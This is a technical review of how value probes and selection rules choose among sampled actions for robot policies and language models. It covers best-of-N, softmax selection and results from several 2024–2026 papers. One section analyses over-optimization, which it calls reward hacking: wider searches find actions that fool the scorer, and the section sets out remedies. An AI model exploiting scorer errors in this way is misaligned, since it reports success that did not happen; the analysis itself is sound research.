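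The choice of layer matters too, since a trained probe can find information that no later layer uses. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a method that does not need such a probe. The experimenters rerun a robot policy at recorded states under different instructions and decode each intermediate representation with the policy's own frozen output stage. This gives an action for each layer, which can show the layer where a change in the input begins to alter the movement. Using the same method before and after an edit to the value signal could show whether the edit affects the action.

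## How a value probe chooses among sampled actions

A selector outside the network can use a probe's score even if the policy itself doesn't use value. But the probes described so far read the activations for the current observation, which is the same for every candidate action. If Pi0.5 samples 16 action chunks for pushing a plate and the probe outputs 0.42 for the current camera image, all 16 chunks get a score of 0.42.

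A selector can make the score depend on the action either by applying the probe to the state that each candidate leads to or by using a probe that takes both the state and the action as input.

### Scoring the next state

If a candidate consists of $h$ actions, its action value is

$$Q(s_t, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{h-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^h V(s_{t+h})\right].$$

In a deterministic environment where no candidate earns a reward during its $h$ actions, a candidate's action value is $\gamma^h V(s_{t+h})$. Ranking candidates by the value of the state they reach then gives the same order as ranking them by action value, so a probe trained only on states is enough if the resulting states are available.

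Zhang and colleagues use the simulator to run the first five actions of each of Pi0.5's 16 candidates from the same saved state. Each candidate $k$ then has a probe score $s_k$ for the resulting image and a reward $r_k$ collected during those actions.

If any candidates complete the task within the five actions, the selector chooses the one among them with the highest probe score. Otherwise it chooses the candidate with the largest $z(r_k) + z(s_k)$, where $z$ subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both taken over the 16 candidates.

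In the first case, the probe is used only to choose among actions that succeeded in the simulator. In the second, if the simulator rewards only success, every $r_k$ is the same and the probe score alone determines the choice. If there are partial rewards, the normalised sum gives reward and probe score equal weight regardless of how much each varies. A difference of 0.001 in reward could then outweigh a large difference in probe score, whereas the formula for $Q$ adds the two in the same units.

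A physical robot cannot go back and try the other 15 candidates. A *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow an action, could replace the simulator. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied selection with Cosmos Policy, a robot policy that outputs a predicted future image along with each action chunk. A value probe could score those images, but any mistakes in them would carry over into its scores. The images predicted for two candidates also differed very little, with an average pixel difference of 0.60% over 194 decisions. A small difference can still matter, since a slipping cup may change only a few pixels, but the probe has to be sensitive enough to detect it.

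### Scoring the state and the action together

A probe on a language model can easily take in both the state and the action. Li and colleagues pass the prompt and a sampled program through Code-LLaMA-7B together and read the activations at the 26th layer. These activations depend on the program as well as the prompt, so different programs get different scores. For text, this also scores the next state, which is the old text with the action appended.

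A robot's action is a list of numbers that the backbone has not processed. The simplest approach is to append some features of the action, $\psi(a)$, to the activations for the state, $\phi(s)$, and fit a linear probe to the combined list:

$$q(s,a) = w^\top\phi(s) + u^\top\psi(a) + b.$$

This probe ranks the actions identically in every state. When we compare two candidates, the state term cancels:

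$$q(s,a_1) - q(s,a_2) = u^\top\big(\psi(a_1) - \psi(a_2)\big).$$

For example, let $x = -1$ if the plate is to the left of its target and $x = 1$ if it is to the right, and let $y = 1$ for a push to the right and $y = -1$ for a push to the left. A push succeeds when it moves the plate towards the target, so the value is 1 when $y = -x$ and 0 otherwise. The best additive probe outputs 0.5 in all four cases. Adding the product $xy$ as an input lets the probe match the value exactly, with $q = 0.5 - 0.5xy$.

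A *bilinear* probe includes such products for every pair of state and action features:

$$q(s,a) = \phi(s)^\top M\,\psi(a).$$

For a fixed action, $M\psi(a)$ is an ordinary set of linear probe weights on the state. Each action therefore has its own probe, and the matrix $M$ determines how the weights change with the action.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared the two kinds of probe on OpenVLA-OFT. The task was to put two mugs on two plates. At 404 recorded states, they ran 32 candidate chunks of eight actions each in a simulator and measured how far the mugs moved. They described each chunk by the first two levels of its *signature*, a set of integrals over the action sequence. The first level adds up each control over time, $\int u^i(t)\,dt$. The second multiplies pairs of controls at different times,

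$$\int_{0 \le t_1 \le t_2 \le H} u^i(t_1)\,u^j(t_2)\,dt_1\,dt_2,$$

where $H$ is the duration of the chunk. This lets the probe tell turning and then moving forward from moving forward and then turning.

The bilinear probe predicted the mugs' movements along each axis with an $R^2$ of 0.90 to 0.98 on attempts held out of training, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 for the additive probe. More flexible nonlinear models improved on the bilinear probe by at most 0.03. OpenVLA-OFT's activations therefore contain information about what an action will do in a particular state, and a simple probe can extract it without running the action.

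The additive probe did well here probably because moving the gripper to the right tends to move a held mug to the right wherever it is. But the same movement raises value on one side of the target and lowers it on the other, so the interaction should matter more for value than it did for position. Jeong and colleagues tested only physical quantities such as positions and distances. Training such a probe also requires trying several actions from the same state, which ordinary recordings of attempts do not provide.

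Zhang and colleagues tried to replace their simulator with a learned scorer that imitates the simulator-backed choices. On RobotWin, the scorer ordered 52.4% of candidate pairs correctly, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

### Three selection rules

The simplest rule is to carry out the candidate with the highest score. The *softmax* rule, which Li and colleagues built into their policy-gradient loss, instead draws a candidate with probability proportional to $e^{q(s,a)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, candidates with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the rule becomes the highest-score rule. As $\beta$ grows, the choice becomes uniform, which is the same as sampling once from the original policy.

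A third rule starts from a default action $a_0$, such as the one the policy would normally carry out, and replaces it only if the best candidate's score is higher by a margin $m$:

$$\max_i q(s,a_i) > q(s,a_0) + m.$$

If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true action value, setting $m = 2\varepsilon$ guarantees that any action that replaces the default is better, because the errors in the two scores can account for a difference of at most $2\varepsilon$. But the rule also rejects improvements smaller than the margin.

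### The policy that softmax selection approaches

Li and colleagues call their method Q-Probe and prove what the softmax rule does as the number of samples $k$ grows. If $p_0$ is the original policy and $\pi_k$ the policy that results from softmax selection among $k$ samples, then

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\pi_k(a \mid x) = \pi^*(a \mid x) = \frac{p_0(a \mid x)\,e^{q(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{b\sim p_0}\big[e^{q(x,b)/\beta}\big].$$

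This limit is also the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(x,a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{p_0(a \mid x)}.$$

The *KL divergence* is zero when $\pi$ and $p_0$ agree and grows as $\pi$ favours actions that $p_0$ rarely takes. Softmax selection therefore approaches the best trade-off between scoring highly and staying close to the original policy.

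The proof has two parts. For finite $k$, the probability of ending up with action $a$ is

$$\pi_k(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{share of the samples equal to } a}{\text{average of } e^{q(x,a_j)/\beta} \text{ over the samples}}\right]e^{q(x,a)/\beta}.$$

By the law of large numbers, the share tends to $p_0(a \mid x)$ and the average to $Z(x)$, which gives the stated limit. Taking the limit inside the expectation still needs justification. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) justifies this step for the same selection rule with the dominated convergence theorem, which applies because the probability of choosing $a$ from any given set of samples never exceeds 1.

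For the second part, substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[q] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this argument and notes that any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

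Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from a reference model has the same optimal policy, so selection can approximate the result of that training without changing any weights. How close it gets depends on $k$ and $\beta$. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \frac{1}{k}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right).$$

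With 16 samples, the bound is 0.09 at $\beta = 0.5$, so the limit is a good description, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the bound is 344, which is too large to guarantee anything.

Selection from a finite number of samples can also fall short of the limiting policy. Suppose that good actions score 1, all others score 0, and the policy samples a good action 10% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the limiting policy takes a good action 99.96% of the time. With 16 samples, selection can take one at most 81.5% of the time, because the other 18.5% of the time none of the samples is good.

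The theorem also applies to any score, however inaccurate, so the chosen actions may not be better even though selection maximises the score subject to the penalty.

### When selection improves the policy

The *policy improvement theorem* connects selection with true value. Suppose that in every state, a new policy $\pi'$ chooses actions whose average value under the old policy $\pi$ is at least $V_\pi(s)$. Then $\pi'$ is at least as good as $\pi$ from every state. The proof applies the condition repeatedly:

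$$V_\pi(s_0) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[r_0 + \gamma V_\pi(s_1)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 V_\pi(s_2)\big] \le \dots \le V_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

The first inequality means that using $\pi'$ for one step and $\pi$ afterwards is no worse than following $\pi$ throughout. The second replaces $\pi$ with $\pi'$ for one more step, and the pattern continues until $\pi'$ chooses every action.

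Selecting the highest-scoring action meets the condition if the scores are the frozen policy's exact action values. The highest of $K$ values is never below their average, and that average equals $V_\pi(s)$ in expectation because the actions are sampled from $\pi$. The softmax rule also meets the condition, since it gives more weight to actions with higher values. So with exact values, neither rule can make the policy worse on average, even with only two samples.

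With approximate values, small errors can accumulate. If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, each choice can be up to $2\varepsilon$ worse than an average sample, and the total loss can reach

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma_h},$$

where $\gamma_h$ is the discount between one choice and the next. For chunks of five actions with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma_h$ is $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$ and the worst case is about $41\varepsilon$. Errors of only 0.01 could then cost 0.41. Real errors partly cancel, so the usual loss should be much smaller, but the theorem no longer rules out harm.

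A second problem is that the probe may estimate the value of a different policy. Suppose a robot can carry a cup through a narrow gap or around it. The frozen policy succeeds 90% of the time through the gap and 70% of the time around it, and it chooses the gap 80% of the time, so its overall success rate is 86%. The training data came from a clumsier policy, which succeeded 30% of the time through the gap and 60% around it. A probe that learned those values perfectly would choose the detour whenever it was among the candidates. With many candidates, the detour is almost always among them, so the success rate falls towards 70%. The theorem would still hold for the clumsier policy, which would succeed more often if the probe chose its actions.

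Selection also changes which states the robot reaches, so a probe that is accurate on the states in its training data may be inaccurate on the new ones. In that case, its average error on old recordings is a poor guide to $\varepsilon$.

### Whether the candidates include a good action

A value probe can choose only from the actions the policy samples. If a good action has probability $p$ per sample, then $K$ independent samples include it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $K = 16$, this probability is $1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81.5\%$ for $p = 0.1$ but only about 14.9% for $p = 0.01$.

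Averaging $p$ over states can be misleading. A policy might sample a good action 10% of the time because $p$ is 0.1 in every state, or because $p$ is 1 in a tenth of the states and 0 in the rest. In the second case, selection cannot help, because the sampled actions in any given state are either all good or all bad.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much choosing among candidates could help Cosmos Policy at 48 decision points in four simulated household tasks. They sampled 16 candidate action sequences at each point, carried out the first 16 actions of each from the same restored state, and let the policy finish the attempt. Choosing a candidate at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, while choosing a successful candidate whenever there was one would have succeeded 79.2% of the time. The whole difference came from six decision points, because at the other 42 the candidates either all succeeded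 or all failed.

The most that selection can gain over a random choice is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t \in M}(1 - q_t),$$

where $N$ is the number of decision points, $M$ the set of points with both successes and failures, and $q_t$ the share of candidates that succeed at point $t$. At the six mixed points, 17.7% of candidates succeeded on average, so the possible gain is $\tfrac{6}{48} \times 0.823$, or 10.3 percentage points. This covers changing one choice per attempt, so a selector that acts at every step could gain more.

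More varied actions did not help. Two movements can be far apart numerically and both miss the handle. When Yuan and colleagues picked 4 of 32 candidates whose movements differed as much as possible, the ideal selector's success rate was 72.9%, the same as with the first four samples.

The tested scores also failed to find the good candidates. Choosing by Cosmos Policy's own estimate of future reward succeeded at 66.7% of the 48 points, slightly below random choice. At the six mixed points, this method never chose a successful candidate, although random choice would have found only about one. In a second test, with 64 decision points from all stages of an attempt, choosing by the reward estimate succeeded at 51.6% of points, against 50.2% for random choice and 59.4% for the ideal selector. Cosmos Policy learned this estimate during training, so these results do not measure how well a probe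 on a frozen policy would choose. They show that a poor result can come from the candidates, the scores or both, and that an experimenter has to run the unchosen candidates to find out which.

### Selecting errors along with value

Suppose the candidates differ, and their scores and true values follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.5. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A candidate's expected true value is half as many standard deviations above the mean as its score, so the chosen candidate is on average about 0.88 standard deviations better than a random one. A perfect selector would gain 1.77 standard deviations.

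The difference arises because a high score can come from a good action or from an overestimate, and taking the maximum favours both. The chosen candidate's score therefore tends to overstate how well it will do, even if the scores of all 16 candidates are right on average.

| Candidates | Contain a good action ($p = 0.1$) | Top score, in standard deviations | True value of the choice (correlation 0.5) |
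|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 34.4% | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 57.0% | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 81.5% | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 96.6% | 2.07 | 1.03 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 2.34 | 1.17 |

How well a probe chooses actions depends on how well its estimates correlate with actual values among candidates in the same state. The probe's $R^2$ over a whole dataset can be much higher because it also reflects differences between states. Even Pi0.5's 94% on matched pairs comes from comparing different attempts rather than different actions from one starting point.

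In this model, extra candidates always help, though quadrupling them from 16 to 64 adds only 0.29 standard deviations. They can do harm if the score is badly wrong about a few rare actions. Suppose 10% of samples are good and score 1, and 89% fail and score 0. The remaining 1% also fail but score 1.2, perhaps because the gripper hides the plate and the probe mistakes the image for a finished task. Choosing the highest score succeeds only if the samples include a good action and none of the deceptive ones, which has probability

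$$0.99^K - 0.89^K.$$

This is 10% for one sample and 70% for 16, and it peaks at about 73% for 23. It then falls to 53% for 64 samples and 28% for 128. The probe is equally accurate throughout, but a larger search is more likely to find its mistakes, which is called *over-optimization* or reward hacking. Requiring an action to beat the default action's score by a margin would not prevent this here, because the deceptive actions score higher than the good ones.

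Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version for language models. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of the score over the policy's own samples, and let $C$ measure how rarely the policy produces the answers of a better policy used for comparison. If the better policy always gives one answer that the original gives 10% of the time, $C$ is 10. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough $N$, choosing the highest score among $N$ samples falls short of the better policy by at most a constant times

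$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

As the number of samples increases, the first term falls because a good answer is more likely to appear, and the second grows because there are more chances to find an error. They also construct cases in which the loss grows this way, so the growth is not just a weakness of the proof.

Their remedy changes how strongly the choice depends on the score. It aims to sample from

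$$\pi(a \mid x) = p_0(a \mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{q(x,a)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each weight grows in proportion to how far the score exceeds $\lambda$, rather than exponentially, so a rare action with an inflated score cannot take over. In the example with deceptive actions and $\beta = 0.1$, this policy takes a good action 89% of the time and a deceptive one 11% of the time. More samples only bring the selector closer to those figures, while with the highest-score rule they eventually make failure almost certain. On GSM8K, with a separately trained reward model supplying the scores, the highest-score rule first gained and then lost accuracy as $N$ grew, while the remedy did not show this decline.

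Linear probes can have the same problem. When Li and colleagues increased the number of sampled programs, the probes trained with squared error and cross-entropy chose slightly worse programs. The probe trained with the policy-gradient loss, which compares programs for the same problem, kept choosing better ones, though the gains shrank.

### Repeated selection in mathematical reasoning

When a selector acts at every step, its errors have more chances to do damage. In guided search, a language model writes several possible next steps for a mathematical solution, and a *process reward model*, a network trained to judge partial solutions, scores each one. The search keeps the few with the highest scores and extends them.

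Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse how this fails. They call a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the right answer. In the simplest version, the search keeps only the highest-scored partial solution, and every score contains independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $N^*$ viable and $N^-$ non-viable candidates, the probability of keeping a non-viable one is at least

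$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^*}\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma + \lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^-}\right]$$

for any choice of $\lambda$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Gamma$ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over a non-viable one before noise. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate has an error above $\lambda$. The second is a lower bound on the chance that at least one non-viable candidate has an error large enough to beat them all.

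For example, suppose one of 16 candidates is viable and its true score is one noise standard deviation above the others. A given non-viable candidate outscores it only 24% of the time, but at least one of the 15 does so 74% of the time. If each step of a long solution has a 5% chance of losing the last viable candidate, the chance of still having one after 20 steps is only 36%.

A wider search is more likely to include at least one viable candidate, but it also adds non-viable candidates that might score well by chance. Joo and Klabjan conclude that more computation may therefore not fix the problem. However, their noise model does not by itself explain why accuracy would fall. If all viable candidates have the same true score, all the others share a lower one, and the noise is the same for every candidate, then a higher top score is always stronger evidence of viability, so more samples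 of the same quality help. A decline in accuracy requires another cause, such as errors that favour a particular kind of wrong step.

Their experiments fit this reading. On MATH500, using a small Qwen model, increasing the budget for step-by-step guided search from 16 partial solutions to 64 raised the share of problems solved from 72.4% to 76.6%. But with a budget of 16, the search did worse than writing 16 complete solutions and choosing the one that the same reward model scored highest, which solved 75.2%. The search had probably discarded solutions based on early scores that would have turned out well.

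Their remedy keeps a varied set of partial solutions, because similar ones are likely to share the same scoring error. To keep $m$ of them, the search maximises

$$\sum_i s_i q_i - B\sqrt{q^\top K q},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of candidate $i$, $q_i$ is 1 if the search keeps it and 0 otherwise, and $K_{ij}$ measures the similarity of candidates $i$ and $j$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant $B$ sets how large the shared errors might be. If similar candidates have similar errors, the penalty is the largest total error that the chosen set could contain. Two unrelated candidates incur a penalty of $1.41B$ and two identical ones a penalty of $2B$, so a near-copy has to score much higher to earn its place.

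This raised accuracy on MATH500 from 72.4% to 76.8% with the smaller budget and from 76.6% to 78.8% with the larger one. When Joo and Klabjan added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores on 100 of the problems, ordinary guided search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and their version lost 1.4%.

The method depends on keeping more than one candidate. A robot has to carry out a single action, so $m = 1$. The penalty is then $B$ for every candidate, and the rule reduces to choosing the one with the highest score.

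## Results in robot policies

Zhang and colleagues tested whether using a probe makes a robot succeed more often. They ran Pi0.5 on three LIBERO-Goal tasks: pushing a plate, putting a wine bottle on a rack and opening the middle drawer of a cabinet. They chose tasks on which *greedy decoding*, which carries out whatever chunk Pi0.5 outputs, succeeds at most about 40% of the time. A selector can improve almost nothing on an easy task such as putting a bowl on the stove, where greedy decoding already succeeds 98% of the time.

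### The experiment with Pi0.5

The selector tries the first five actions of each of 16 sampled chunks in the simulator. If any chunks complete the task, it picks the one among them with the highest probe score. Otherwise, it picks the chunk with the highest sum of normalised reward and probe score. The random baseline samples 16 chunks in the same way, picks one at random and carries out its first five actions.

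| Task | Attempts per method | Greedy | Random | Probe-guided | $p$, probe-guided against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push plate | 300 | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% | 0.003 |
| Wine rack | 300 | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% | 0.026 |
| Middle drawer | 150 | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% | not reported |
| All three, pooled | 450 | 31.1% | 36.9% | 42.4% | 0.061 |

The $p$-values come from McNemar's test, which pairs the two methods' attempts and counts only the pairs in which one succeeded and the other failed. Zhang and colleagues call the pooled result borderline and report no gain on the drawer task.

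The gains required much more computing time. An attempt at pushing the plate took 482 seconds with the probe, 230 with random choice and 22 with greedy decoding. Compared with random choice, each additional success with the probe required about 39 minutes of computing on the plate task, 47 on the wine rack task and 185 on the drawer task.

The rows of the table are probably not independent. The pooled run had 150 attempts per task, and the 300 attempts each for the plate and the wine rack seem to include those plus 150 from a later run. If so, subtracting the pooled results shows that the later runs had 133 successes in 300 attempts (44.3%) with the probe and 99 in 300 (33.0%) with random choice. Over all 750 distinct attempts per method, the success rates were 43.2% and 35.3%. The probe's advantage over random choice therefore appeared again in new data and is unlikely to be luck.

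The smaller pilot runs are much less reliable. With 50 attempts per method, probe-guided choice beat random choice on the middle drawer by 16 percentage points, but with 150 attempts the gain was only 2 points. On the wine rack, probe-guided choice was 2 points behind in a test with 32 candidates.

### What the baselines measure

The random baseline, which picks one of 16 samples at random, is equivalent to using Pi0.5 normally, except that it is slower. The samples are independent draws from the same distribution, and the choice doesn't depend on what they contain, so the chosen action has the same distribution as a single ordinary sample. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes this point about its own random baseline, which picks one of two samples.

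This equivalence fails when the candidates are altered copies of one action. In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026), the candidates for Cosmos Policy were the policy's own action chunk and six modified versions of it. Picking one at random lowered the success rate by 8.1 percentage points compared with always using the policy's own chunk. A selector could therefore beat random choice and still do worse than the policy without a selector.

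Greedy decoding is a less suitable baseline for Pi0.5. The random and probe-guided methods replan after five actions, while greedy decoding carries out the decoded chunk directly, and Zhang and colleagues do not say how many actions that involves. If it is more than five, greedy decoding responds later when the plate slides off course. On the plate task, random choice beat greedy decoding by 7 percentage points, even though it does not score the candidate actions. That difference may also be partly chance, since the two methods were within 1.4 points of each other on the other two tasks. The paper's abstract highlights the rise from 26.7% with greedy decoding to 44.3% with the probe, but only 10.7 of those 17.7 points are a gain over random choice.

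### What the probe contributed

Even the gain over random choice does not measure the probe's contribution, because the selector also had access to whether each candidate had completed the task and what reward it had earned, which the random baseline did not.

Knowing which candidates succeed can greatly raise the success rate, even without a probe. Suppose that the plate is close to its target and each five-action sequence has a 5% chance of finishing the task. A random choice finishes it 5% of the time, while a selector that tries 16 sequences and picks a successful one finishes it $1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%$ of the time. Over ten such planning points, the chance of finishing is 40% with random choice and over 99.9% with the selector. Real candidates are less varied, so the selector would help less, but the gain to explain is only 8 to 11 points.

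Zhang and colleagues do not report a baseline that uses the same selector without the probe. It would try the same 16 candidates, pick at random among any that complete the task, and otherwise take the one with the highest reward, breaking ties at random. If the reward is given only for success, this baseline would choose at random until some candidate completes the task. The probe's contribution would be the difference between the full selector's success rate and the baseline's. They also do not report how often any of the 16 candidates completed the task, which would at least show how much the success check could have helped.

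The drawer result is inconclusive. A success check cannot help if the gripper never grasps the handle, because no candidate is within five actions of success. But a probe would also fail if all 16 candidates missed the handle.

A second useful baseline would replace the Pi0.5 probe with one fitted to DINOv2. The two probes predicted success about equally well offline. If they also chose actions equally well, the selector would not depend on anything specific to the robot policy.

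A much simpler method, also possible in the simulator, is to repeat the whole attempt until one succeeds. In the 482 seconds that a probe-guided attempt takes, greedy decoding could make about 22 attempts at pushing the plate. If each had an independent 26.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. Some starting positions are harder than others, so the true figure would be lower, but probably still well above 44.3%. Zhang and colleagues describe their selector as a diagnostic tool, not a way to run a robot, and this comparison of running times supports that description.

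### A scorer that needs no simulator

A practical selector would have to judge the candidates without trying them. Zhang and colleagues trained a "student" to imitate the choices of the simulator-backed selector. The student opened the top drawer in 43 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 of 50 for random choice. It opened the middle drawer in 23 of 50 attempts, compared with 25 of 50 for random choice. On RobotWin, the student ranked pairs of candidates correctly only slightly more often than chance.

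The top-drawer result is less impressive given that greedy decoding had opened the same drawer in 82% of 50 attempts in an earlier screening, close to the student's 86%. Chance could also explain much of a difference of eight successes in 50. On the middle drawer, the success rate of random choice varied across three runs, at 32%, 37% and 50%.

The student for RobotWin learned from only 346 recorded decisions, so it may have failed more because it had too little data than because the features were limited.

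### A value head inside a tree search

*V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned value estimate against a baseline with the same simulator and success check. It builds on VLAPS, a planning method from *Improving Pre-Trained Vision-Language-Action Policies with Model-Based Search* (2025). VLAPS builds a tree of simulated futures in which each branch is an action chunk. It extends the tree until it finds a simulated success or runs out of time, then carries out a chunk from the start of the tree and plans again. It chooses which branch to extend using a bonus $U$, which favours chunks to which the robot policy assigns high probability and that the search has not tried often.

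Ren and colleagues add a value head, a small nonlinear network that reads the activations of Octo, an open robot policy, while Octo's own weights stay fixed. It predicts the same kind of discounted outcome as the probe of Zhang and colleagues. The score of a chunk $a$ becomes

$$\hat v(s') + U(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the simulated state after the chunk. Everything else stays the same, so a difference in success comes from the value term, apart from chance.

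| LIBERO tasks | Octo alone | Search, 600 s | With value, 600 s | Search, 1,800 s | With value, 1,800 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 37% | 82% | 85% | 87% | 93% |
| LIBERO-10 | 38% | 77% | 75% | 81% | 85% |
| Average of five suites | 60.2% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 91.6% |

With the default limit of 600 seconds per attempt, the value head made no difference on average, but search without a value estimate raised Octo's success rate by 27 points. Some of that gain came from VLAPS's library of 2,000 action chunks, which its developers drew from successful attempts. The result still shows that a simulator and a success check can improve a policy a lot without a probe.

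With 1,800 seconds, the value head was 3.2 points ahead (458 successes against 442, in 500 attempts each). An unpaired test gives $p \approx 0.09$, so the gain is suggestive. Ren and colleagues treat differences of 1 to 3 points within one suite as inconclusive, and put more weight on the 6-point difference on LIBERO-Object and the 4-point difference on LIBERO-10.

They also single out one hard LIBERO-Object task, on which the value-guided search succeeded from 17 of 20 starting positions and the plain search from 13. In the main evaluation, which used 10 positions, the value-guided search succeeded from all 10 and the plain search from 6. If the 20 results include these 10, the two methods tied on the other 10 positions, with 7 successes each.

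Ren and colleagues found that in 13 of the value head's 15 failures on the three hardest LIBERO-Object tasks with the 600-second limit, the search used up all its time before the robot had moved. The head's estimates for the available branches were all between −0.01 and 0.02, too close together to guide the search. They explain that every branch is still far from success at the start of a hard task.

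Distance from success alone is unlikely to explain values this low. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per decision, a certain success would have to be about 390 decisions away to have a value of 0.02, and each decision covers several actions. The head more likely predicts that Octo will fail from all of these states. It learned from Octo's unaided attempts, and on LIBERO-Object 93% of the recorded states had a label of 0. A state therefore gets a value near 0 if Octo would fail from it unaided, even if the search could succeed. More search time would not fix those estimates, but training the head on attempts made with the search might. Ren and colleagues suggest this as future work.

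They have not yet tested a head trained on shuffled labels. Any extra term in the score could change how the search explores, so this control would show whether the gains at 1,800 seconds depend on accurate value estimates.

### Backing up after a predicted failure

A probe can also help without ranking any actions. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) trains a small network on a frozen policy's activations to predict whether the current attempt will fail. When the predicted probability passes a threshold, a controller called Backtrack pauses the policy and moves the arm back along its recent path, and the policy tries again from there. The network reuses activations the policy has already computed and adds less than 1% to the policy's parameters. Backtrack doesn't need a simulator or several candidate actions at run time.

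The controller replays in reverse the motion the arm actually made, not the motion the policy commanded. If the table blocked a downward movement, reversing the command would lift the arm too far. Backing up past a grasp also reopens the gripper. But Backtrack cannot put a displaced object back, so it helps only if the policy can still complete the task from the changed scene.

Landeg and Tambe tested three policies on LIBERO-Long (also called LIBERO-10). They gave the unaided policy the same number of steps as Backtrack, including the steps Backtrack spent backing up.

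| Policy | Success without Backtrack | Gain, all five seeds | Gain, the two seeds not used to choose settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | +7.4 points | +7.2 points |
| Pi0-FAST | 85.3% | +7.1 points | +7.4 points |
| Pi0.5 | 94.7% | +1.6 points | +0.7 points |

The gains for SmolVLA and Pi0-FAST are clear and hold on seeds not used for tuning. For Pi0.5, the 95% interval of 0.06 to 3.14 points barely excludes zero, and the gain on the held-out seeds is less than half as large. On the shorter LIBERO suites, the effect ranged from −0.4 to +5.1 points. Backtrack also improved SmolVLA by 2.4 to 5.2 points in all twelve configurations tested on MetaWorld, a different simulated benchmark.

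Backing up can also ruin an attempt that would have succeeded. If a share $F$ of unaided attempts fail and a share $S$ succeed, and Backtrack rescues a fraction $c$ of the failures and disrupts a fraction $b$ of the successes, the success rate changes by

$$cF - bS .$$

When failures are rare, interrupting even a few attempts that would have succeeded can cancel the benefit. In an offline test of the Pi0.5 network, 4.9% of attempts failed. A threshold of 0.99 flagged 80% of the failures and 2.0% of the successes, which is 39 correct alarms and 19 false ones per 1,000 attempts. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 flagged 96% of the failures and 6.1% of the successes, or 47 correct alarms and 58 false ones. On LIBERO-Long, a version of Backtrack that used the lower threshold and could back up for up to 150 steps reduced Pi0.5's success rate by 1.9 percentage points.

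A probe used to trigger retreats has different requirements from one used to rank candidate actions. An error that raises every candidate's score equally does not affect a selector's choice, but it could push Backtrack's single score over the threshold and trigger a retreat. Information that cannot distinguish candidates, such as a bad starting position, is still useful for predicting failure.

The results do not show how much the timing of the retreats matters. A controller that backed up as often as Backtrack, but at random moments, might also free some stuck attempts. Comparing the two would separate the benefit of a second try from that of predicting failure.

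### Critics trained outside the policy

Value estimates can come from sources other than the policy's own activations. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot behaviour, distinguishes scores computed by the policy or its world model from those of an independent verifier. Gains from an independent verifier show that value estimates are useful for choosing actions, but they are not evidence of what the policy represents.

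*Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) presents V-GPS, an early method for choosing a general-purpose robot policy's actions by their estimated value. V-GPS trains a separate critic on about 175,000 recorded robot demonstrations. The critic takes a camera image, an instruction and an action, and outputs an estimate of the action's value, so it can score candidates without a simulator or access to the policy's weights. Its training uses bootstrapped targets. It also lowers the estimates for actions unlike those in the data, so that the selector doesn't choose unfamiliar actions because of inflated scores.

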